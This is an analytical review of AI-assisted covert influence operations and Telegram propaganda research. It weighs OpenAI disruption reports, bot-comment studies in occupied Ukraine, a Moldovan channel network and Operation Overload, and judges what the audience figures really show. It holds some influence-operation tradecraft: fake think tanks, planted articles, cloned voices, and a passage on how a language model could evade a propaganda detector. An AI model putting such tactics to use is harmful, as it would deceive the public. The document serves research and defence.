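Something similar happened to a later operation on Instagram. "Trolling Stone", which OpenAI described in February 2026, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its accounts commented on Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music with AI-written complaints about his treatment, and one reader replied "eh????".

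### New accounts on X

Poor English may have limited the Bad Grammar operation, but better writing has not been enough to make newer operations succeed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns from this year. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often linking to a genuine news story. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", posted comments and political cartoons about American trade policy.

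Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. At the June event, Albert Zhang, one of the investigators, said some had about three views. X accounts connected with Tech and Tariffs were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI's report puts the activity in Category One, while CyberScoop gives ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns.

X's recommendation feed could have shown these posts to strangers, but there is no sign that it did so on a large scale. In an internal report, the operators behind Data Center Bandwagon studied Facebook's recommendation system, groups and advertising tools, and proposed testing different topics, formats and audiences. According to the models, this strategy should work on a platform with a feed, because each new post is another chance of success. OpenAI does not give the number of posts, so the campaigns may have failed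 because the strategy doesn't work or because they made too few attempts.

### Fish Food: one prompt, very different audiences

"Fish Food", an operation described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, involved accounts with real audiences. It was linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some of the AI-generated content appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also produced batches of English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

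A single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers in late January 2026, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers at that time.

OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the tweets. This is reasonable, and few case reports offer as clean a comparison, since the model, prompt and platform were all the same. But follower numbers do not explain the whole gap. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views, so it got between three and four times as many views per follower. Reposts, X's recommendation feed or the wording of the tweet could each account for the rest. The smaller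 account may also have had a higher share of fake or inactive followers. OpenAI gives figures only for the two extremes, and nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random.

Both accounts were on X and had the same reply function, reposts and feed, so a gap this large can arise without any difference in platform design.

On Telegram, OpenAI matched four posts by four accounts to another batch of ChatGPT output. Two of the posts quoted the other two, which made them look like a conversation. In another case, three channels used comments from one prompt to promote an article by REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to these accounts. It saw no mainstream news outlets pick up the content, and placed the operation at the top of Category Three because it had spread so widely on social media.

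One prompt suggests that Rybar itself saw distribution as the valuable part of its business. A user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, which included managed X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another document set out plans for campaigns in Africa, with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no on-the-ground evidence that Rybar had carried out these plans.

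### The International Burke Institute: few views, many subscribers

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an operation built around a fake community of experts. The International Burke Institute claimed to be based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website listed well-known academics, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

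The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts that promoted the website on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also replied to real Substack users and asked them to follow the institute. Typical posts received few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers.

The operation's Telegram channels looked more successful, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had generated logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their posts. Some of these channels occasionally mentioned the institute or shared its posts. OpenAI matched ChatGPT's output to posts on one of them, a German channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three.

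ChatGPT's documented contribution to the operation was promotion and logos. According to OpenAI, its models produced neither the institute's articles nor its sovereignty reports. The operators copied most of the articles, and some others read like machine translations from a Slavic language. Other AI tools may also have been used. The summary of *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt's analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives ChatGPT a larger role, crediting it with helping to build the institute, including its papers and index. The institute had listed the Council's own experts without their agreement. Brandt's point that the operation built something reusable still stands, since the website and subscribed channels can serve the next campaign.

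### False fronts: going round the platforms

The two operations with the highest ratings this year relied much less on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

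Dark Clark, a Russian influence operation, ran the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that the centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The local people it hired apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and produced most of its material themselves. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

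They also made fakes, though these were a minority of their work. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another clip, during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

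The hoax that travelled furthest started in Peru. The operators reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one of these events, and a Polish outlet then repeated the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. At each step, someone with an audience or authority accepted what came before as genuine, so the follower counts of fake accounts hardly mattered.

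OpenAI rated Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it has given an influence operation, because a prominent person responded to it. The rating does not measure how many people believed the stories. An official denial may have introduced the water rumour to people who had not heard it. The operators' reports are also unreliable, because the operators wanted to impress their superiors and sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused. The Peruvian school event is better supported because a news outlet covered it independently.

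The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran war and to write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Four.

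One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The outlets also differed in how they accepted work. According to NPR, Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, while Daily Kos hosted a persona in its community section, where anyone can post without prior review by staff, much as on social media.

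Good writing may matter more where an editor decides what to publish than it does on social media. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian authors sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar operation would have struggled more a few years ago. In the formula for reach, appealing text raises R because people share it more, and text that convinces an editor also brings a much larger V, the article's direct audience.

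OpenAI had rated earlier operations Category Four for planting articles. Trolling Stone received this rating even though its Facebook Pages typically had only a few hundred followers. An operation from China received the same rating for placing articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them, though OpenAI could not measure their engagement. A third operation, "No Bell", published articles in African media by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

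Outside investigators also looked into Godsin, so OpenAI's account can be partly checked. OpenAI pointed to 53 articles under his name. An investigation in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, which had run some of his articles, counted 77 republications, 45 of them on sites associated with one South African media group. Once one outlet in a group accepts an article, the group's other outlets may also carry it, much as one Telegram channel forwards another's posts.

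### Do broadcast channels give AI propaganda more reach?

The audience figures in these cases count different things, so they are hard to compare.

| Operation | Where the content appeared | What AI produced | Evidence of an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (2024) | Comments in other people's Telegram channels | Comments; help with posting code | Very few likes or replies | One |
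| Chinese campaigns (June 2026) | Mainly X | Comments, cartoons, edited images | Little or no engagement | One (CyberScoop: 1 and 2) |
| Fish Food (February 2026) | X, Telegram, websites | Posts, comments, translations, some videos | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch; 1.4 million subscribers to Rybar's main channel | Top of Three |
| Burke Institute (August 2026) | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack, Telegram | Posts, replies, channel logos | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Lower end of Three |
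| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | About a dozen online outlets; social media comments | Polished articles, pitches, comments | Almost 100 articles; one outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Four |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Fake research centre, audio clips, schools, news reports | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | Official denials; a response from a member of the European Parliament | Five |

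OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute case does not establish that broadcast channels give AI propaganda more reach. The operation's social media posts had few views while its Telegram channels had thousands of followers, but views and followers are different measures. The report gives no view counts for the Telegram posts, although Telegram displays them and OpenAI could have collected them.

Operators can also buy subscribers, or an existing page along with its followers. There is no evidence that the Burke operators did so. No Bell, however, used a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower" that had started out as "Farmtown5", which suggests that No Bell's operators acquired it from someone else. OpenAI does not say when the Burke channels gained their followers. If most of them subscribed before the operators began using ChatGPT, AI did not attract them, and the same applies to Rybar's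 1.4 million followers.

It is also unclear how much of the channels' content was AI-generated. For most of them, OpenAI's evidence of AI use consists of a logo and some requests for summaries, so these channels' follower counts are very weak evidence of how many people AI-generated text reached.

Even view counts for every post would not isolate the effect of platform design, because the channels and the social media accounts differed in other ways. Lahme Ente regularly published political commentary for German readers, while the institute's accounts mostly advertised an obscure website. The channels may also have been older, or have gained readers from links in other channels. Any of these differences could have given the channels a larger audience even if the platforms had the same features.

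The other cases don't support a general advantage for Telegram either. Bad Grammar was active on Telegram and stayed in Category One, but it planted comments and did not run its own channel. Its failure is therefore evidence against planting comments, and doesn't show that broadcasting on Telegram is ineffective. The most-viewed AI-generated post in these cases, with more than 150,000 views, was on X.

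The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that AI-generated content reaches more people when the account or outlet that publishes it already has an audience. Fish Food is the clearest example, and the planted articles fit the pattern, although their readership is unknown. A broadcast channel may still be a good place to build or keep an audience. To test that, researchers would need view counts from new channels and new accounts that post the same material at the same time, or from established channels before and after they start using AI.

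## Telegram datasets: coordinated channels and automated comments

Researchers who study Telegram download millions of public messages and look for accounts or channels that behave too much alike. An AI company instead starts with a prompt and looks for the post it produced. The Telegram researchers can catch operations that never used a commercial chatbot, but they don't have the prompts, so they usually have to infer whether AI wrote the text.

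An operation on Telegram can comment in other people's channels or run its own. Comments reach an existing audience, but only for as long as the channel's administrator allows them. An operation has complete control over its own channels, but they start with no readers.

### Comments in occupied Ukraine

The most detailed study of commenting is *Digital occupation* (July 2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and OpenMinds, a company that works against influence operations and whose partners include Ukraine's government. The researchers collected 2.9 million comments posted on 110 Telegram channels between January 2024 and April 2025. They chose channels that had open comments and a clear link to a Ukrainian city or region under Russian occupation.

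Researchers identified 3,634 accounts that behaved like bots in Telegram channels from occupied Ukraine. These accounts had written 96,684 comments, about 3% of the total. The researchers then searched for the same accounts in an archive of 4,500 other channels, mostly based in Russia, and identified another 144 channels from the occupied regions. This gave them 316,790 comments by the suspected bots in channels tied to occupied Ukraine.

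The main signs of automation were unusually frequent posting and identical comments, especially when several accounts used the same text. On average, the accounts left 84 comments a day in the occupied-territory channels. Few had profile photos, and many had usernames that looked like random letters. One account, "kewalian", kept its username while its display name changed from Maria Gorbunova to "Xaro. T". The accounts posted at roughly the same hours as real users, so posting times did not help identify them.

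None of these signs proves that a program ran a particular account, and the count may include a few very enthusiastic real people. The method will also miss accounts that post rarely and never repeat themselves.

The comments praised Russian rule and attacked Ukraine. Nearly 50,000 criticised President Zelenskyy or the Ukrainian leadership, while thousands of others dealt with local matters such as repairs to the water supply. The share of openly pro-Russian comments was almost twice as high in the occupied-territory channels as in the other channels where the accounts were active. DFRLab interprets this as an attempt to create the appearance of local agreement. Under one post, five of the six comments came from suspected bots. The study does not measure how many residents read the comments or whether any changed their minds.

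The researchers attribute the tactic to Telegram's lack of a home feed where users could easily come across unfamiliar channels. A new channel would have had to build an audience, while a bot could comment in a channel that already had one. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) described channel posts as arriving in chronological order, without recommendations, which was still a fair description at the time. Telegram launched a feed on 2 December, so the researchers' explanation is now weaker for new channels that the feed recommends.

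Commenting accounts are also easy to replace. Between 8 and 10 April 2024, 208 of the accounts stopped commenting and at least 110 new ones appeared. Another 124 stopped on 3 September, and 159 became active within three days. Because these accounts had no audience of their own, the operation did not lose subscribers with them, as it would with a channel.

One account, @nieucqanoberr, was active only on 11 May 2024. It posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats in about 14 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds. Most accounts in the network posted isolated comments without joining discussions, but this one adapted its comments to what other people had written. Telegram often removed such hyperactive accounts quickly, but only after they had posted many comments.

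### Who replies, and who deletes

In *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*, Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2025) studied similar accounts in 13 mostly Russian-language channels. Their dataset of 17.3 million messages combines older channel history with messages they recorded live between 16 August and 16 October 2023. Telegram's export of a channel's history leaves out deleted messages, so the researchers could compare it with the live recording to see which comments had been deleted.

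Two of the researchers read the messages in one lightly moderated channel and labelled accounts by hand. They looked for random or Western-looking usernames and for replies unrelated to the comment above them. For example, when one user complained about Russia sending skilled workers to the front, an account replied with a statement about Ukrainian paramilitaries. The researchers then searched the other channels for exact copies of these accounts' longer messages, since ordinary users rarely repeat a long text word for word. Each match led to another account with more messages to search for.

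This process uncovered 6,250 accounts in a pro-Russian network, which wrote about 78,000 messages, or 1.8% of those recorded live. The share was 5.4% in one small channel. More than half of the accounts were active for less than a day. The researchers also found a pro-Ukrainian network of 53 accounts and about 2,700 messages. Its accounts copied one another but not the pro-Russian network, so the two probably had different operators. Kireev and colleagues do not attribute either network to a state.

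Almost all the pro-Russian messages were replies to a post or to another comment. A user must join a channel's attached group to write there without replying, and joining alerts the moderators. Few people would see such a message anyway. Readovka, a Russian channel with more than two million subscribers, had only about 10,000 members in its attached group.

The pro-Russian messages received an average of 0.42 replies and the pro-Ukrainian messages 0.65, compared with 0.43 for messages by ordinary users. Kireev and colleagues suggest that users may not have been able to tell the accounts from real people. The comparison does not establish that, because the accounts mostly wrote fairly long messages about politics and the war, while ordinary users also wrote things like "Yes" and "Why?". A provocative comment about the war might get more replies than a one-word message, even from people who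 recognize the account as fake and want to insult it.

The figures do show that real readers noticed some of the comments. OpenAI reported that the Bad Grammar operation's Telegram comments received very few likes or replies, but fewer than one reply for every two messages seems to be normal in large Telegram channels. Views would be a better measure of reach, but Telegram does not provide view counts for comments.

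#### Moderation by administrators

Telegram blocks some accounts for suspicious activity but, according to Kireev and colleagues, does not moderate disinformation campaigns. Each channel's administrators and the moderators they appoint do that work, and they can delete messages and ban accounts. They have little information to judge by, often just a name, a username and the message itself. The results of their moderation varied greatly between channels.

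| Channel | Subscribers | Comments by the pro-Russian network | Share of these deleted | Share of all messages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 809,000 | 13,430 | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| Shtefanov | 78,300 | 2,250 | 87.5% | 15.2% |
| Nexta | 1.02 million | 18,130 | 84.1% | 19.6% |
| SamaraNews | 17,900 | 270 | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| KK | 492,000 | 316 | 45.2% | 13.3% |
| Readovka | 2.3 million | 37,110 | 38.5% | 16.5% |
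| Topor | 1.25 million | 3,860 | 29.6% | 26.2% |
| Rudoi | 26,900 | 804 | 19.9% | 7.9% |

About 700 of the network's comments remained in RT's channel, compared with nearly 23,000 in Readovka's. Shtefanov's moderators told the researchers that they tried to check every message. Topor deleted the network's comments only slightly more often than other messages, so its moderators may not have been looking for propaganda.

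Oddly, RT, a Russian state outlet, had the highest deletion rate for pro-Russian propaganda. Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues say in their companion paper, *A Telegram Dataset of Propaganda and its Moderation*, that the reason is unclear. They also cannot distinguish a moderator's deletion from a user's own, though they have no evidence that users often delete their messages.

A high deletion rate may not reduce reach much, because a comment that stays up for an hour under a new post may already have had most of its readers. Kireev and colleagues could not measure how quickly moderators deleted comments.

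#### An automatic detector

The researchers then built a detector that an administrator could run. It converts a reply and the message above it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A small neural network classifies the pair as ordinary conversation or the work of the propaganda network. The researchers trained it on about a month of messages and tested it on the next four weeks.

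The paper reports a detection rate of 97.6% from a single message, although its detailed results give 97.4%. Human moderators averaged 86.0% in the three channels that deleted propaganda most aggressively. On topics absent from the training data, such as the Israel-Hamas war, the detector scored 93.0% and the moderators 81.2%.

The two rates measure slightly different things. The moderators' figure is the share of propaganda comments they deleted, and doesn't count any genuine comments they deleted by mistake. The detector's figure is the share of messages it classified correctly in a test where half were propaganda, whereas the real share was 1.8%. If the detector is wrong 2.6% of the time on both kinds of message, then out of 10,000 comments it would catch 175 of the 180 propaganda comments but also flag about 255 of the 9,820 genuine ones. Most of the flagged comments would be genuine.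 The paper does not give separate error rates, so the real result could be better or worse, but an administrator would be wise to check flagged comments before deleting them.

When the researchers used GPT-4 to shorten and restyle 1,000 messages from their test data, the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 95.7%. But GPT-4 did not have the comments that these messages answered. The detector depends partly on the mismatch between a message and the comment it answers, which a language model can remove if it has the comment. An account like @nieucqanoberr may therefore be harder to catch than this test suggests.

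### A network of channels in Moldova

DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova's local political discourse* (March 2025) describes an operation that ran 39 channels of its own, named after Moldova's regions. The channels dated from May 2024 and promoted the pro-Russian politician Ilan Shor. They mixed claims that the government was corrupt and that the European Union threatened Moldova's sovereignty with local news, pictures of cute animals, and a daily "Good morning" and "Good night". An analytics service listed the channels' location as Russia, and a website they promoted was registered with a Moscow company.

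The evidence of coordination here is much stronger than in most Telegram research. The researchers collected 56,276 messages and found that nearly 12,000 had timestamps matching those of other posts to the second. More than 2,500 identical messages appeared across the channels, even after the researchers excluded short greetings. One channel, named after the capital, Chișinău, was the main source, and its messages consistently had exactly 38 forwards each.

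Thirty-eight forwards is one for each of the other channels in the network. If the forwards went to those channels, no outside reader forwarded these posts. A post that had failed to spread beyond the operation would still show 38 forwards, and anyone who used forwards to measure popularity would be badly misled.

The 39 channels had just over 17,000 subscribers in total, an average of about 440 each. The number of people was probably lower, since one person could subscribe to several channels and some subscribers may have been fake. Readovka had about 135 times as many subscribers as the whole network. A comment under one of its posts could therefore have had more readers than a message posted in all 39 channels, even if only a small share of Readovka's subscribers opened the comments.

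Running channels can still be worthwhile. Apart from its operators, only Telegram could delete the network's posts, and a subscriber in a small Moldovan town may matter more to a Moldovan politician than a thousand readers in Russia. Some operations have larger channels, such as those connected with the Burke Institute. But a network can produce tens of thousands of posts and still have a very small audience, as the Moldovan one did.

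### How often channels forward and copy one another

Forwarding is also common among ordinary channels. In *TeleScope* (Gangopadhyay, Dessí and colleagues, 2025), 19.6% of about 120 million messages from 71,048 public channels were forwards, compared with 8.1% in the earlier Pushshift collection. This difference does not show that forwarding more than doubled, because Baumgartner and colleagues started the Pushshift collection with English-language far-right and cryptocurrency channels, while 82% of the TeleScope channels are in Russian. Both teams found new channels by following forwarded messages, so both samples probably overrepresent channels that take part in forwarding.

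Copying is even harder to interpret. *TeraGram* (Golovin, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.9 billion messages from about 712,000 channels and groups, and only 53.7% of the messages were unique. Much of the repetition is harmless, such as greetings, bare links and advertisements, so two channels may post the same text only because they share an advertiser. The Moldovan evidence of coordination is convincing because it combines long identical texts, exact timing and uniform forwarding.

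Timing alone can also mislead. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, studied 938 public Telegram channels and grouped those that forwarded the same sources. Channels in the same group published original posts within the same ten-minute windows more often than chance would predict. Each channel looked normal on its own, so examining them one at a time would have missed the pattern. But the sample does not identify which channels, if any, belong to influence operations, and shared owners or scheduling software could produce the same pattern without any attempt to influence politics.

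Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram During Political Turbulence*, examined 2,038 messages about Venezuela from nine channels run by major news outlets. They looked for near-identical posts by different channels in the same hour or day and found none above their main threshold, even when American forces captured President Maduro in January 2026. This suggests that a shared news event does not by itself make news channels publish the same text.

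However, the sample is weak. RT supplied 71% of the messages, while CNN and Sky News supplied one each, so there were few opportunities for a match. The researchers again found nothing after shuffling the timestamps, which shows that their method does not produce false matches. To show that it can detect real coordination, they would need to test it on a known network such as the Moldovan one.

### Comparing Telegram with Reddit

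The Venezuela study could not be used to test whether coordinated posting is more common on Telegram than on Reddit, a platform of discussion communities where members post and reply, because no two Reddit communities in its data posted about Venezuela on the same day. The data included 246 Reddit posts spread over 67 days.

In a later paper, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) analysed a larger dataset of 353,223 records from six large Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. They scored each source higher when its messages were similar in meaning, came in bursts and shared phrases with other sources, and lower when its vocabulary was more varied. Telegram channels generally scored higher than Reddit communities, and the pro-Russian channel Intel Slava scored highest in four of the six events studied.

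This does not show that Telegram's design encourages coordination. A channel represents one editorial team, while a Reddit community contains thousands of people who write in different ways, so a channel's messages would probably be more alike even without coordination. Reddit data were also available for only two of the six events.

The scores are a poor guide to which channels belong to influence operations, and the authors had no confirmed cases to test them against. WarTranslated, a Ukrainian-aligned channel that translates material from the front in Ukraine, had the highest score for the diplomacy between Trump and Ukraine. Rybar, the pro-Russian network from the Fish Food case, ranked last among the Telegram channels every time, largely because it writes in Russian and so shares few phrases with English-language channels.

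In their dataset, the median Telegram message had about 12,500 views and 19 forwards, while 5% of messages had more than 200,000 views. The messages come from six well-known channels with at least 200,000 subscribers each, so these figures are weak evidence about small channels. A single forward can reach thousands of people or just one, so it isn't possible to tell from the number of forwards how many views came from outside the channel.

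### How researchers infer AI authorship

None of these datasets contains direct proof that a language model wrote a particular post. In the occupied-territory channels, the evidence consists of odd phrasing, excessive formality and grammatical but absurd comments. Some comments were accidentally anti-Russian. DFRLab believes the operators used language models to rewrite one message many times.

That is plausible, but only 106,598 of the 316,790 comments, about a third, were unique. The rest were repeats, which an operator can post without AI. Repetition was also one of the signs researchers used to find the accounts, so the sample probably overrepresents operators who used AI badly or not at all. An operation that varied every comment well would be harder to find.

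In Moldova, the signs were awkward Romanian and profile pictures that looked AI-generated. One message switched from formal to informal address halfway through and used the wrong gender for "week", and the same mistakes appeared in several channels. This is good evidence of machine translation from Russian, but the errors could have come from an ordinary translation program rather than a large language model.

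Kireev and colleagues do not say whether the accounts they found were automated, and Golovin and colleagues do not study accounts run by language models. These studies therefore provide good evidence about coordinated posting on Telegram, but only indirect evidence about what AI adds to it. Even coordination is usually uncertain. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out in *TeleTwin* that studies of real channels cannot establish with certainty which ones coordinate, so they built a simulation.

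### What happens when comments are closed

Closing a channel's comments keeps out commenting bots but also prevents readers from publicly correcting mistakes. An operation that runs its own channel loses little by closing comments, whereas an independent channel loses its readers' corrections in exchange for keeping out operations like the ones that targeted Readovka and Nexta.

Open comments do not guarantee that users will correct false claims. In the Ukrainian study, occupation authorities or officials ran some of the channels, and residents could face danger if they contacted people outside the occupied areas. Few residents may have been willing to contradict a pro-Russian comment in public. In such places, bots may have reached an audience through the reply function and met very little correction, although the researchers did not count corrective comments.

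As a middle option, administrators can keep comments open and delete selectively. The results from Nexta and Shtefanov show that people can remove more than 80% of a network's comments this way. Kireev and colleagues saved the text of deleted messages, so other researchers could check how often administrators also deleted corrections.

The existing data cannot show whether closed comments increase or reduce an operation's reach, because channels without comments cannot appear in a dataset of comments. The initial 110 channels in the Ukrainian study were required to have open comments, and Kireev and colleagues mostly chose channels where they had already seen suspicious replies. Both samples would also miss channels whose administrators had closed comments because of bots, so some of the worst-affected channels may be absent.

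Larger collections don't solve this problem yet. TeraGram includes more than 700,000 channels and 4,017 discussion groups attached to channels, but this ratio of under 1% isn't a reliable estimate of how many channels allow comments. The researchers found new chats through forwarded messages and downloaded the most-forwarded ones first, which can easily miss discussion groups. A better test would compare the same channels' views before and after their administrators opened or closed comments. The results would still need careful interpretation, because administrators may close comments just when a controversial post is attracting unusual attention.

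## The same operation or purchase compared across platforms

A Telegram channel with open comments and one without usually have different owners, subjects and readers, so a difference in their audiences could have several causes. Researchers can rule out some of these by following one operation across several platforms. The operators, their aims and often the video are the same on each platform, so a difference in audience is more likely to come from the platform.

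A difference in results between platforms may still come from something other than their features. TikTok's users differ from X's, and a video about Moldovan politics may interest one group more. Operators may also put more effort into one platform, for instance by running more accounts or buying fake likes there. Platforms also differ in enforcement, meaning how they find, demote or remove inauthentic accounts and their posts. One platform can remove most fake accounts while another with an almost identical interface removes hardly any.

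"Sneer Review", an operation probably run from China, is a small example. According to OpenAI, neither of its Facebook Pages had any followers. On Reddit, one post got 44 upvotes, while two others did not stay up. Tweets by its main X account typically got around 10,000 views each, and its two TikTok videos got 25,000 likes between them. X and TikTok seem to have given the operation an audience that Facebook did not. But followers, upvotes, views and likes measure different things. The operation also used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on its own X and TikTok posts, so some of the likes and views may be fake too. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), later examined X accounts likely linked to the operation and found no traction apart from artificial amplification.

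### Operation Overload

Several research groups have followed a much larger campaign, Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026), written for the German research centre CeMAS, calls the campaign Russian and says it had begun by September 2023. It typically produces short videos that carry the stolen logo of a broadcaster such as Euronews or the BBC and tell a false story about Ukraine or a European politician.

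The operators also email their fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask whether they are real. A published fact-check shows the story to the outlet's own readers, even if it labels the story fake. Checking the fakes also takes up the fact-checkers' time.

In June 2025 CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a non-profit that tracks disinformation, published a study of the campaign's output, which Gilbert reported for WIRED in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The researchers found 230 different items from the year to June 2024 and 587 from the eight months to May 2025, almost four times as many per month, though they may also have become better at finding them. Most of the newer items involved AI tools that anyone can use. In one video, the operators took footage of a University of Montpellier lecturer talking about a research prize and cloned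 her voice so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD.

CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* mentions more than 700 emails, while Gilbert gives a figure of up to 170,000. The smaller figure is probably the number of different messages and the larger one the number of copies, since there were more than 240 recipients and sending 700 messages to 240 addresses would make 168,000 copies.

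CheckFirst describes Telegram as the campaign's central hub, and more than 600 channels there shared its content. Bot accounts posted it on X and Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. The campaign reached TikTok in May 2025, and 13 accounts there collected three million views before TikTok demoted them. Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts by then, while the researchers said X had done very little.

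#### What the platforms removed

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, published a less alarming account a month later, *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). It covers roughly 300 accounts that were active on X, Bluesky and TikTok between April and June. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, and TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90%. The analysts found no substantial interest from real users in the posts that were still online.

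Many of the likes and reposts were probably fake. On X, one group of bots made all its reposts within the same minute, while another reposted once a minute for hours. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, and one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. ISD found no bots on Bluesky, where posts averaged less than one like each. That average may be a better guide to real interest than the bigger numbers elsewhere, because nobody seems to have inflated it.

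The two studies' findings on TikTok differ widely. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found 13 accounts with three million views in total, an average of about 230,000 each. ISD found more than 60 accounts but no notable real engagement. These findings can both be right, because ISD judged engagement from the posts that remained, less than a tenth of its TikTok sample, and TikTok may already have deleted the most-watched videos. ISD also looked for signs of genuine interest, such as likes from real users, whereas CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted views. One of ISD's own examples, an account that posed as a Euronews journalist, had nearly 300,000 views, close to the CheckFirst average.

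Somebody was clearly faking likes, so some of the three million views may also be fake. The figure is best treated as an upper limit on how many people those 13 accounts reached.

Accounts of X's response appear to conflict mostly because they cover different periods. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) covers January to March, when about 80% of the posts it identified stayed online, which fits the complaint that X did very little. The higher removal rate comes from April to June.

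*Stolen voices* also describes the one item in a sample of 135 that reached a large real audience on X, a video falsely claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. A well-known conspiracy account shared it, followed by other prominent accounts with no connection to the campaign. It got more than 4.2 million views, more than all the videos from the 13 TikTok accounts combined. As in the Fish Food case, the account that shared the content mattered a great deal, but here the operation did not control that account.

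#### Telegram is missing from the comparison

ISD left Telegram out because Overload's posts there often seem to address Russian speakers, not the foreign publics the campaign targets elsewhere. This is sensible for a study of foreign interference, but it removes the only platform built around broadcast channels, and the one the campaign used most as a hub. Six hundred channels could have a huge combined audience or, like the Moldovan network, a very small one. The published figures compare X, TikTok and Bluesky, which all have replies and feeds, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how a one-way channel would have changed the campaign's reach.

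The campaign has continued despite high removal rates. Meyer documents 141 different videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026, mostly on X, with false claims about 53 politicians. That is more than two a day, about the rate at which CheckFirst and Reset Tech found new items for the whole campaign a year earlier. In November, Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) reported on the campaign's efforts in Spain.

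The campaign also exploited riots in France. Mukhina (2026), in *Covert Russian network uses France’s riots to paint Macron’s government as weak*, relays a Reuters report and mentions 2.8 million views, but that figure is for "pro-Russian posts", which could include many that Overload did not make.

### Buying the same fake engagement on seven platforms

Overload's operators chose how much effort to put into each platform. An experiment can control this by making similar purchases on every platform. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe such an experiment in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, carried out for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025 they published 126 non-political posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. They paid commercial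 sellers for fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers, and identified 30,011 inauthentic accounts that delivered them.

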